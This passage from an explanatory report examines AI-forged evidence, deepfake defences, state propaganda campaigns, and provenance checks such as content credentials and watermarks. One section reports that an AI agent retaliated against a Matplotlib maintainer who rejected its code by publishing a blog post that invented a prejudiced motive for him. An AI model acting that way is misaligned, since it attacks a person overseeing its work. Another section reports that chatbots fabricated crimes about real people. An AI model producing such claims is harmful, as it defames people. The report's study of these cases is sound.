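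Even in this case, where the fakes were crude and the judge was alert, four of the nine suspect exhibits remained unresolved. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes another American judge, Scott Schlegel, who warned that the technology was already good enough that many people would struggle to spot a fake.

*AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, a February 2026 article by CivAI and the National Center for State Courts, illustrates that warning. CivAI used a popular consumer AI model to remake one of the videos and one of the group chats. The article calls the original video "incredibly primitive" by current standards. But CivAI modelled its new video on the old fake, which looked very little like Haas, so it would still have failed Kolakowski's comparison. A forger who worked from the genuine video would have a better chance of passing, though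 asking Haas to testify in person could still expose the fake.

### An accuser on trial in Daegu

A forged document can also turn a true accusation against the person who made it. In *증거조작으로 뒤바뀐 피고인...공판검사가 밝혔다*, the Korean reporter 윤 (2026) relays such a case from prosecutors in Daegu, South Korea.

In South Korea, a person accused of cheating someone out of loan money used AI to forge a cash withdrawal slip and conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app. Police accepted the forgeries and dropped the fraud case.

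If those conversations had been genuine, the complaint would have been false, and knowingly filing a false criminal complaint is a crime in South Korea. The accuser therefore became the defendant. At the trial, the suspect testified under oath in line with the forged documents.

The prosecutor handling the trial listened to the accuser's continued protests and went back through the investigation file, according to 서울신문's *AI로 만든 ‘가짜 카톡’에 피해자가 피고인으로… 억울함 풀어준 검사* (2026), a report in a national daily. The prosecutor then traced bank accounts, carried out a search and concluded that the suspect had forged the chats and the slip.

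Prosecutors withdrew the charge against the accuser. They detained the suspect, who is in their twenties, and brought charges including perjury and obstructing officials by deception. This is the prosecutors' account, and the suspect may dispute it.

The forged slip presumably described a withdrawal that the bank had never recorded. As with Pike's supposed transfer of 5,000 euros, the bank's records could have settled the matter before anyone charged the accuser.

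Some invented figures show why investigators might turn on an accuser like this. Suppose police receive 100 complaints of fraud, 80 true and 20 false. Of the 20 innocent suspects, 16 have a genuine chat that clears them. If only 5% of the 80 guilty suspects can forge a convincing one, police will see 20 chats, 4 of them forged, and the accuser will be wrong in 80% of the cases where a suspect produces a chat.

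If AI lets half of the guilty suspects forge a chat, police will see 40 forgeries alongside the same 16 genuine chats, and the accuser will be wrong in only 29% of those cases. Investigators who still trust such chats as they used to will suspect accusers who are probably telling the truth. Even the old figure of 80% would be far too low to justify charging an accuser based on the chat alone, because one in five accusers charged would be innocent.

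It is less clear that the Daegu forgeries had to be good. Asia Business Daily's *Police Cleared '14 Billion Won Fraud' with Forged Documents* describes a similar mistake in a case over construction payments, although the article's text gives the sum as 1.4 billion won. Police dropped the case after relying solely on the suspect's forged documents without verifying them. A prosecutor then checked the accounts and found that the money had gone towards existing debts, not construction. If investigators don't check documents, a mediocre forgery may work about as well as an excellent one.

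### A balance of 23 won

In Busan, also in South Korea, an AI-forged document helped a fraud suspect stay out of detention. He used it to defend himself rather than to accuse someone else, but the judge did not detect the forgery.

Financial News' *Man in His 20s Uses AI Forgery to Fool Judge* (2026) describes a 27-year-old who, prosecutors say, used AI to forge a medical licensing certificate and records of cryptocurrency holdings, and took about 320 million won (about $220,000) from investors between August and October 2025. When prosecutors asked a court to detain him, he submitted a certificate showing a bank balance of 900 million won and promised to repay everyone. The court denied the request.

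About a month later, he had repaid nothing. The prosecutor remembered the forged medical certificate, began to doubt the bank certificate as well, and traced the account. It held 23 won, or less than two US cents. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant and charged him in February 2026 with fraud and forgery.

In *Man accused of fraud arrested* (Jung), a prosecution official describes the images as "nearly impossible to distinguish with the naked eye". Prosecutors had some reason to stress this, because the man had presented similar forgeries to both the prosecutor and the judge. But their account of how they caught him supports the description, because it mentions no visible flaw. They became suspicious because he broke his promise and had forged other documents, and the bank's records confirmed their suspicions.

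The certificate's influence on the judge is uncertain. According to both reports, the court took the promise of repayment into account, and a judge might have accepted that promise from someone with less money. The certificate probably helped by making the promise believable. The court could have avoided the mistake by checking the balance with the bank before deciding.

### Forgeries with official backing

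CivAI and the National Center for State Courts briefly describe a Florida case that is closer to Halloran's. A woman spent two days in jail on a charge of breaking a protective order, a court order that restricts contact with another person. The evidence was text messages that her former boyfriend had allegedly fabricated with AI. "No one verified the evidence," she said. Prosecutors dropped the charges after eight months.

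If the allegation is right, the forger needed to convince the authorities only long enough for the police to arrest her. Official action can make a forgery more credible without adding any evidence. Anyone who later heard about this case would have heard about the arrest first, and might have assumed that someone had checked the messages.

The risk is greater if the forger is an official. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported in June that Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, had removed an officer from frontline duties while it investigated whether the officer had used AI to create evidence in several cases. Doing so could amount to perverting the course of justice. Beschizza (2026), in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*, cites a BBC report that this may be the first such case in Britain.

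*Politibetjent efterforskes* (Thomsen, 2026) adds that in June investigators had made no arrests and the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England, was working with the force. In late October, Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) still described the officer as under investigation. The allegation is therefore unproven, and it could cover anything from inventing a photograph to having a chatbot write up a real interview.

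If an officer fabricated evidence, the usual paperwork would offer little protection. Police records show who collected an item and who has handled it since, and they can be complete and accurate even if the officer who collected the item also fabricated it. A defence lawyer would have to look for evidence outside the officer's control, such as footage from a shop's camera or a witness who gave a statement to someone else.

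Erica Yew, a California judge, has described how a forgery could gain official backing without any official acting dishonestly. CivAI and the National Center for State Courts recount her example, in which someone generates a false vehicle title and hands it to a county clerk. The clerk, who has no training in spotting forgeries, enters it in the public records. The forger can then ask for a certified copy and present it in court.

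This is a scenario, and Yew did not say it had happened. It still limits the advice to check a document against official records, because some records are only copies of what people submitted. An office that accepts documents from the public can certify that it received one, but that doesn't establish that the contents are true. A bank's ledger doesn't have this weakness, because customers don't write the entries.

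### Defendants who blamed AI

Other defendants have claimed that genuine evidence against them was fake. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Did It"... But It Was a Lie After All* describes four South Korean defendants who blamed AI, though only two disputed a recording.

In June 2024, one of those two assaulted a person who was filming him smoking in the street. He said that AI had manipulated the video but could not support the claim, and a Seoul court fined him 500,000 won, about $350. A lift's security camera recorded the other assaulting a police officer. He also said the footage was manipulated, but the court convicted him on the officer's testimony and other evidence.

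The second claim was harder to believe from the start. The smoker's victim had made the first video and could in principle have altered it before giving it to the police. A lift camera normally belongs to the building and records everyone, so a forger would have needed access to the system or to the copy that police collected. The officer's testimony was separate from the footage, so a court that had thrown out the video could still have considered the testimony.

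The other two defendants used AI as an excuse. One had sent a victim 103 emails, some with screenshots of sexual videos, and his lawyer blamed a malfunctioning AI program on his phone. The other was on trial over a murder threat posted online, and his lawyer suggested that AI might have written the comment that the threat replied to, in which case there would be no identifiable victim. Neither argument worked. Both defendants accepted that the messages existed, so we can learn little from their cases about whether people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

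Rejecting a claim of forgery because the defendant "could not prove it" is troubling, since an innocent defendant might be unable to prove it either. The smoker may never have had the original file or the money for an expert. The court may well have had better reasons that the brief account leaves out. Yongwoo Cho, one of the lawyers quoted in the article, says that when a defendant disputes a video, investigators should collect other evidence that places the defendant at the scene, such as public transport card records.

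Such records would help with only part of the dispute. A transport card could show that the smoker was in the right street at the right time, but not that he hit anyone. It would be much more useful against a defendant who claimed to have been in another city.

CivAI and the National Center for State Courts report that defence lawyers in the United States have begun to use the "deepfake defense". Like the South Korean cases, this shows that defendants are trying the argument, but not how often it works. A prosecutor who decides that a disputed recording is too risky to rely on may drop the case, and a newspaper looking for failed excuses would then have no verdict to report.

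### Synthetic doubt at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, will probably face the same claim in cases with far more at stake. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, calls it "synthetic doubt", an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or AI-altered. For example, a commander recorded giving an unlawful order could say that somebody cloned his voice.

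The International Criminal Court already relies on material that could be challenged as a deepfake. Videos from social media were an important part of the case when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli in 2017. The Court's judges have not yet ruled on a claim that evidence was a deepfake, so Dashti proposes how they should respond to one.

Dashti emphasises that questioning a video takes less effort and money than defending it. Anyone can say that a video might be fake, but answering may require the original file, the phone that recorded it, records from the platform that hosted it and an expert to examine them all. Even an objection that the judges never accept can delay a trial or reduce the video's weight. If the Court demanded a full forensic examination of every file, it would lose genuine evidence from people who could not afford one. But a poor defendant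 might have no way to challenge a real fake if the Court ignored objections until someone proved forgery.

Dashti's solution has three stages. First, the side offering a piece of evidence explains where it came from, how it was collected and who has kept it, in more detail if the case depends on it. Second, the side objecting gives a specific reason for doubt. A platform label that contradicts the file's supposed origin could be enough, but the general claim that videos can be deepfaked is not. Third, the judges order as much further examination as the problem deserves. They might ask for the original file, appoint an expert or give the evidence less weight.

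The second stage raises the same difficulty as the case of the smoker. The Court's founding treaty forbids placing "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused, and requiring them to justify a doubt seems to do that. Dashti replies that the accused has to point to a problem, which is much easier than proving a forgery. If they can't, the item still isn't treated as proven, and the prosecution still has to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same rule applies to prosecutors who call defence evidence fake. Dashti compares this rule with the Court's existing requirement that defendants give notice of an alibi, which does not oblige them to prove it.

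This reply is convincing only if the accused can examine the item. Someone who has seen only a compressed copy of a video can't point to a fault in the original. Dashti accepts this and says judges should not reject an objection as too vague when the other side holds the material needed to make it precise.

In the dispute with Pike, Halloran would fail the rule's second stage by saying only "Anyone can clone a voice now", but would pass with either "The call supposedly took place at three o'clock, when I was under anaesthetic" or "Pike refuses to hand over the phone that recorded it". A guilty Halloran could probably think of something specific too, but specific claims are easier to check. The hospital has a record of the operation, and the director can ask Pike about the phone.

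A lying defendant might still cast doubt on a genuine photograph by trying detectors until one flags it as fake. Dashti would accept a credible alert from detection software as a reason for closer examination. But one AI model in Yu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 16.6% of genuine photographs. If a defendant tried five detectors with that error rate, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one would flag a given genuine photograph would be about 60%. Real detectors share many mistakes, so the true chance would be lower, but still higher than with a single detector. Dashti asks for details of the software and its error rates, but judges would also need to know how many other detectors the defendant had tried.

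Evidence from war zones is especially vulnerable to such objections. Witnesses may be dead or in hiding, and messaging apps may have removed a video's metadata before an investigator found it. Dashti therefore argues that missing content credentials should normally count neither for nor against an item.

Careful storage records can show that a file has not changed since investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine at that point. Investigators often calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the file was already fake when they collected it, the hash will still match.

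Dashti cites 2026 research by McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen in which the Court's judges were alert to AI-edited and AI-generated material and to what each side should do when it submits recordings from members of the public. Their awareness is reassuring, but in the detection experiments some warnings and lessons mainly made people more suspicious of genuine items.

### Forgeries that never become cases

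Like the historical record, these reports cover only forgeries that somebody questioned, so they can't show how many polished ones passed. In several cases, the forger was unlucky or careless in ways that had little to do with the quality of the forgery. The Mendones plaintiffs filed a genuine video of Haas alongside the fakes. The Busan suspect repaid nobody. If he had sent each investor a small first instalment, the prosecutor might not have checked his bank balance for months.

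The South Korean cases also come from an institution with an interest in publicising them. 법무부's *공소청법안* (2026), a justice ministry bill, followed a decision to abolish the prosecution service in October 2026 and divide its work between an agency that brings charges and another that investigates serious crime. Prosecutors in Daegu and Busan therefore had good reason to advertise what their own investigations had achieved. In June, four months after the Busan charges, the headline of 이데일리's *AI로 '23원→9억원' 계좌조작…"보완수사 통해 잡아냈죠"* (2026) still credited the prosecutors' follow-up investigation.

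This doesn't make the bank records less convincing, but it probably affected which stories reached the newspapers. Prosecutors had less reason to announce a forgery that the police had caught first, or one that had fooled everyone until an appeal. The Daegu account also mentions only briefly that prosecutors had themselves taken the innocent accuser to court.

In the United States, CivAI and the National Center for State Courts say that AI-generated evidence is mainly a problem in cases where people represent themselves. They know of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted any. Lawyers risk their careers by doing so, and some presumably question clients whose evidence looks too convenient. But a client could deceive a lawyer, and a forgery that a lawyer presents and explains may attract less suspicion than the same forgery from someone without a lawyer. The low number of known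 cases involving lawyers could reflect honest practice or better concealment.

Many disputes end before anyone tests the evidence. An employee who sees a convincing screenshot may resign in return for a reference, and a defendant may plead guilty to a lesser charge to avoid the risk of a trial.

To get a first estimate of how many screenshots are forged, a court could choose some at random from closed cases and compare them with the phones or accounts they supposedly came from. If it checked 300 and found no forgeries, the true share would probably be below 1%. The sample would have to include cases that ended early, though, and many of the phones would already be gone.

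## Cases from politics, schools, workplaces and online disputes

Most accusations never reach a court. They spread on social media, through a school's e-mail or in a company's complaints inbox, where nobody has a court's powers to investigate. Most of what we know about AI's effect in these settings comes from single incidents. The main exception is a Russian-linked propaganda site whose operators began using a language model after the site had launched, which let researchers compare their work before and after.

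### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a constant supply of new articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators copied articles word for word from a few other sites, mainly the hard-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and swapped in their own site's name. After that date, they used a language model to rewrite the articles. The researchers could date the change because the model sometimes left notes in the published text, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the article's source.

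Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. That comparison leaves out two quiet months just before the switch; including them would have made the increase look larger. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

The site also began to draw on more sources. It had relied on partisan outlets, whose articles already had the right slant, but a model could add that slant to a mainstream report or translate one from Russian. The researchers measured variety using entropy, which is low when a text keeps to one topic and higher when it covers several. The average entropy per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more of them.

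In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets moved readers towards the author's view. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

This is good evidence that AI increased the number of articles without reducing their quality. It provides little evidence about what happens when AI cleans up bad writing, because the older articles were copied from other outlets and had no clumsy prose to repair. If anything, AI added surface faults. Some articles ended with a note explaining that the text favoured Republicans or took a cynical tone about NATO, as the operators had instructed.

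Most of these articles made no accusations and were there to make the site look like a newspaper when it published one of its dozen or so invented scandals. The best known, from November 2023, claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. The brokers who handled the yachts denied it. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim when he explained why he opposed more aid, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

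### How Storm-1516 builds an accusation

The yacht story belongs to a campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that several sources attribute the campaign to Russian state actors and that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll farm. Russia has denied interfering in American elections.

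The fullest public account is a May 2025 report published by SGDSN, France's national defence and security secretariat. Its agency for foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, studied 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. In more than half of them, the operators probably hired amateurs to play a whistleblower, record a voice-over or act out a scene. The quality was uneven, as the performers mostly read from a script and many of those speaking French or English had strong Eastern European accents. One video showed a forged article from the British newspaper The Independent dated after the video's release.

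From early 2024, the operators also used AI to generate faces and voices. SGDSN notes that this let the supposed whistleblowers show their faces, whereas earlier actors had often hidden theirs. It also let the operators impersonate a real person connected to the target.

| Accusation | Evidence offered | What counted against it | Would better workmanship have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's wife spent over $1 million at Cartier (2023) | Video of a supposed shop employee | Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg | Yes, a swapped face would have hidden her identity |
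| She bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million (2024) | Forged invoice | Inconsistencies in the document | Yes, at least for a while |
| Kamala Harris injured someone in a hit-and-run (2024) | Video of a hired actor | Microsoft traced it to the network | Probably not |
| Senate candidate James Talarico assaulted a pupil (2026) | AI-made video of a former pupil | The real former pupil denied it | No |
| Senate candidate Sherrod Brown (2026) | Fake newscast using a former intern's name and picture | The real former intern denied it | No |

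Fortune (2024) described the Harris video as typical of the group, and the American videos of October 2026 follow much the same template. The AI-made witness has an advantage over an actor because a reader who searches for the name finds a real person who did study or work in the right place. But that person can also object, unlike an invented witness. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported the former pupil's denial within days. Haya Akbik, the former intern, told the Associated Press that the claims in her name were "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

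The two videos also differed in quality. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, told the Associated Press that the one about Brown was a "fairly low-tech fake", while AI had probably generated the one about Talarico. The operators released the Brown video in the last two weeks of a campaign, so they probably didn't think polish was essential.

### What the operators pay for

The operators are more consistently careful about distribution. In 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a throwaway social media account, often in the name of the supposed whistleblower. In at least half, a foreign news site, usually in Africa or the Middle East, then published an article about it. For example, a story about a German minister in Nigeria appeared on YouTube one day, on a Nigerian news site the next, and in pro-Russian channels the day after, with the Nigerian site as the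 source. Soviet forgeries travelled from newspaper to newspaper in much the same way.

SGDSN is confident that the operators pay for this. At least seven of the articles carried labels such as "sponsored". One site, The South African, admitted receiving about 620 euros for an article, and the owner of an American account on X admitted taking $100 to post a video about illegal voting. AI has made the videos much cheaper to produce, but their makers still pay to reach an audience.

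People who fabricate accusations also give their sources a track record in advance. A fictitious environmental journalist, Jules Vincent, posted about ecology for twelve days before accusing Zelensky of planning to bury toxic waste. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a later operation in which 91 fake articles appeared under one byline before the accusation. Writing 91 articles would once have taken a person months, so language models may help most with creating a history for the author, which they can't do for a document.

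NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced the spread of two videos about a Senate candidate, evidently the ones about Talarico. A month-old account with few followers posted them on 20 October, and fifteen automated accounts shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, unchanged, and it reached roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

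X suspended the original account and one of the large ones, but copies were still online a week later. Meduza reports that X also banned the network's most productive outlet, an account with more than 630,000 followers, after Bloomberg asked about it, but reinstated it a week later.

Bloomberg counted more than 190 of the campaign's invented stories by April 2026 and found that the network was producing them twice as fast as a year earlier. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-made videos for the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. AI presumably made that pace easier to sustain, though elections in Hungary and Armenia also gave the operators more to do.

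The monitoring company NewsGuard found that 20 of the network's false claims about France drew 194 million views in 14 months. View counts don't measure how many people believed the claims, because a view can come from a bot, a person scrolling past, or somebody reading a post that mocks the claim.

### The Epstein pictures

On Friday 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released more than three million documents, photographs and videos from its investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By Monday, pictures were circulating that seemed to show New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a child with Epstein. AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted more than 21 million views on X for seven fakes involving Mamdani and other politicians.

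The Mamdani pictures came from an account that labelled itself a parody. CBS News' *Images of NYC Mayor Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein are AI-generated* reports that the account's owner seemed almost disappointed that people believed them, and wrote that Mamdani was "purposely" a baby in one, which would make the photograph 34 years old. That did not match the real files, where an e-mail placed Mamdani's mother, the film director Mira Nair, at a party in 2009, when Mamdani was 18. Google's software also found the company's invisible watermark in the pictures.

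These forgeries reached millions even though they had a content error, a technical trace and a joke label at their source. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones posted one that got more than 1.5 million views, and he said the chatbot Grok had called it real. The timing helped considerably, because the release had just shown that many famous people really did know Epstein, and the fakes could build on the real e-mail about Nair.

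Another fake was a screenshot of an e-mail to Epstein from the former presidential candidate Nikki Haley. It was dated Saturday 7 January 2014, but that day was a Tuesday, and the Justice Department's files contained no such e-mail. A picture of Epstein with the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado was an altered photograph of him with an American businessman. It was harder to establish whether the picture of Epstein with his arm around the British politician Nigel Farage was fake. Full Fact's *No evidence viral image of Epstein and Farage is real* (2026) reported only that experts thought it was probably AI-made.

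The Haley e-mail is the most instructive of these cases because, unlike Pike's screenshot, it supposedly came from an archive that anyone could search. But readers have to do the search themselves, and with three million documents, almost any claim about the archive's contents sounds possible.

NewsGuard then tested how easy it is to make such pictures. AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard prompted three image generators to show Epstein with five world leaders. Grok Imagine produced images of him with all five, Google's Gemini with four, and ChatGPT with none. One company's refusal therefore does little to stop a forger who can try another company's tool.

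### The case that AI has changed little

Some researchers doubted from the start that AI would make much difference. Tulin and colleagues summarise the best-known version of this argument, in which Simon, Altay and Mercier said in 2023 that AI was unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation. The DC Weekly case contradicts them on quantity but supports them on quality.

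Publishing many articles matters less if few people read them. *Disinformation update*, from the newsletter gnidaproject, describes REST Media, a website that long promoted itself through Storm-1516's distribution network. The site closed in March 2026, blaming "sustained and coordinated pressure", but according to the newsletter, most of its articles had fewer than a thousand views.

Even a large audience may consist mostly of people who already agree. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study who has tracked Storm-1516 for years, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", and that such campaigns reinforce existing beliefs. This is one expert's judgement, and reinforcement can still do harm. A voter who already dislikes a candidate may become angry enough to turn out. Lisa Kaplan of the research company Alethea thinks this is the aim in the final weeks before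 an election.

The sceptics also have a good example of people blaming AI for something more mundane. In August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages of sympathy for Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former employee for defamation. The messages were stilted, and almost nobody saw them until real users shared screenshots and speculated that Reynolds had paid for an AI bot campaign. A small news outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was behind the messages. National media suggested that a foreign government might be responsible, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that one might be targeting her.

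Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, examined the accounts and found what looked like an ordinary commercial bot network. The accounts used AI to comment on whatever was in the news, argued both sides of politics in three countries, and followed many cryptocurrency promoters. Their owners were probably preparing to sell them as fake followers, but Reynolds still had to deny publicly that she had hired the bots.

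In this case the false accusation was the one against Reynolds, and people made it without forged evidence. The bots mattered because their messages were unconvincing. If the messages had read like those of 37 ordinary Australians, probably nobody would have taken a screenshot. Thomas concludes that the damage came from readers' existing willingness to believe that Reynolds might hire bots.

The sceptics' case is fairly strong for mass campaigns, where attention is scarce and most people have already taken sides. It is much weaker for a private accusation like Pike's, which only has to reach the director.

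### A school principal's voice

In January 2024, a recording spread through the Baltimore suburbs in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. The school district put him on leave. He received threats, and police guarded his home. More than three months later, police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and said he had used AI to clone Eiswert's voice after Eiswert began looking into Darien's handling of school money. In 2025, Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations and a four-month jail sentence, under a plea that concedes the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt.

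How realistic the recording sounded mattered more here than in any of the political cases, because the voice was the only evidence. A typed transcript from an anonymous sender would surely have done less harm. But forensic analysts who examined the recording for the police found signs of AI and of editing, including added background noise. Eiswert's union representative said almost immediately that it was fake, but few people listened.

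The forger also had inside knowledge, since the voice complained about staff members by name. Trusted people then helped spread the recording. It was e-mailed to three teachers, one of whom told police that she had forwarded it to a student who she knew would spread it quickly. Most parents heard it from somebody they knew.

Investigators identified Darien as their suspect by linking the e-mail account to him through its recovery phone number and internet records. This evidence would have been the same even if the clone had been better.

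### Photographs of damage

Disputes over money are smaller but resemble Halloran's case more closely because one company employee often decides them from pictures. In August 2025 The Guardian reported on a woman who rented a flat in Manhattan through Airbnb and left early. The host claimed more than £12,000 for damage and sent photographs that included a cracked coffee table. Airbnb reviewed the photographs and told her to pay £5,314.

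The guest noticed that the crack looked different in two photographs of the same table, and argued that somebody had altered them digitally or with AI. Airbnb changed its decision only after the newspaper asked about the case. It then refunded her whole booking and said it could not verify the host's pictures. Nobody established how the host had made them.

Current generators mostly avoid the kind of surface fault that helped her, but the fault was already there when Airbnb first ruled against her. As in the Korean fraud cases, the reviewer seems not to have checked, and a host with good ratings may have seemed more reliable.

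Buyers can also fabricate evidence against sellers. Wired reported in December 2025 on a Chinese crab seller whose customer sent videos of dead crabs and asked for a refund. The seller, who had raised crabs for years, noticed that the numbers of males and females changed between videos and that one crab had nine legs. Police confirmed that the videos were fake and detained the customer for eight days. A shop assistant might have noticed the extra leg but probably wouldn't have checked the sex of the crabs. A better generator would avoid the extra leg but may well still get the numbers of males and females wrong.

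### An accusation from an AI agent

In all these cases, a person decided to accuse someone, but in a February 2026 case that may not have happened. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting a personal "fiefdom". The rejected change and the post were both public, so the basic events are not in doubt.

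It is less clear who was responsible. An anonymous person later said they were the agent's operator and had not told it to attack anyone. This is hard to check, and blaming the software is a convenient excuse.

The post is also a borderline case of fabrication. Shambaugh had rejected the code, and the agent found real examples of his own work to make him look hypocritical, but it invented his motive for rejecting it. Fluency probably did matter here, because a badly written rant from an unknown account would have been easier to ignore. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. He thought this was because the post was well written and readers saw it before they knew the background.

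The technology site Ars Technica then covered the affair and had to retract its article because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Unlike the false statements on the agent's blog, these carried the authority of an established publication.

### Crimes that a chatbot invented

Chatbots can also produce false accusations that nobody intended. In 2023 a law professor asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. One answer named Jonathan Turley, described an incident on a class trip to Alaska, and cited a Washington Post article from 2018. Neither the article nor the trip was real, and the answer placed Turley at the wrong university.

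When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer gave his correct home town and number of children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that European law requires personal data to be accurate and that a small disclaimer is not enough.

Polish does more harm here than in most of the other cases. An invented citation looks exactly like a real one, and true details about a family make the false one beside them easier to believe. Readers also have no forger with a grudge to suspect. But checking is unusually easy, because anyone who looks for the Washington Post article will find that it doesn't exist.

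A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the United States and lost in May 2025. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer, which meant that Walters had suffered no loss.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have a better case. It sued Google in 2025 because the AI summary above Google's search results included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. The summary cited real pages, but the claim did not appear in them. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the summary. Someone choosing an installer has less reason than a journalist to open the links, and is under no pressure to tell the company why they went elsewhere.

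## Checks that do not depend on how a document looks

The hospital director needs a test for Pike's chat log that is as simple as searching for the Washington Post article that ChatGPT invented. The test also has to let true evidence through. In another version of the story, Halloran is guilty, and a cleaner overhears Halloran asking a supplier for money in an office, records it on a phone, and leaks the recording to the director through a messaging app. A good test should expose the log as fabricated and support the recording.

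### Content credentials

A camera or program that supports content credentials writes a short record of what it did, such as taking a photograph or generating a picture with AI. It then signs the record and a hash of the file with a secret key. The director can use the signer's public certificate to check that nobody has changed either since. The signature usually belongs to the company that makes the camera or software, so it identifies the tool and not the person using it.

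A C2PA record is stored inside the file and is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record. Wu and colleagues note that converting a file or uploading it to a platform can also remove the record. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 pictures posted on X in April 2026 that were apparently made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. None had a C2PA record, because X removes such data from uploads.

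Even an intact credential can accompany a lie. Suppose Pike saves a second phone's number under Halloran's name, types both halves of the conversation and takes a screenshot. If the phone signed its screenshots, every statement in the credential would be true, because a real phone captured a real screen at the stated time. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, describes a simpler trick in which someone photographs an AI-made picture on a monitor, and the camera records a new, genuine-looking photograph. His article appears in the *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), a collection of papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for American federal courts.

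An honest label doesn't make a claim true either. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China. Although the publisher had labelled it as AI-generated, the authorities detained them because the bridge had not collapsed.

### What a missing credential means

The cleaner's recording almost certainly has no credential. Daniel notes that Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, but that the vast majority of photographs people submit as evidence still carry no provenance data.

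Suppose 2 of every 100 genuine items have a valid credential and no forgeries do. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 100/98, or about 1.02, in favor of forgery, so the director should ignore it.

If adoption rises until 90 of every 100 genuine items have a credential, forged items will be 10 times as likely as genuine ones to lack one. Among 20 forged and 80 genuine items, 28 would lack a credential, and 20 of those (71%) would be forged. That would help the director considerably. But the other eight would come from truthful people who have old phones or whose messaging app removed the record, and the director would have good statistical grounds to doubt them. Wider adoption could therefore hurt the accusers who are least able to afford new equipment.

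### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is harder to lose because the generator hides it in the pixels. It survived X's processing in at least some of Ali's pictures. OpenAI's checking service found the company's watermark in 36 of the 200 AI-made pictures and in none of 200 real photographs.

OpenAI had only just started adding the mark, which helps explain why only 36 of the 200 pictures had it. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had the mark, compared with 36 of the 55 (65%) posted from that day on. Some of the other 19 may have been older pictures that people posted late.

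If the 65% rate held, and the director initially saw a 50% chance that one of Pike's photographs was fake, finding no watermark would lower that chance to about 26%. This assumes Pike used OpenAI's service. If Pike used a generator that adds no watermark, the chance would stay at 50%.

Forgers can also remove watermarks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 method called MarkNull that strips invisible ones. Visible ones are easier to remove. The monitoring company NewsGuard used a free tool to take the moving logo off 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora. When a watermark survives, it can be very useful. Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalised American senator in July 2026.

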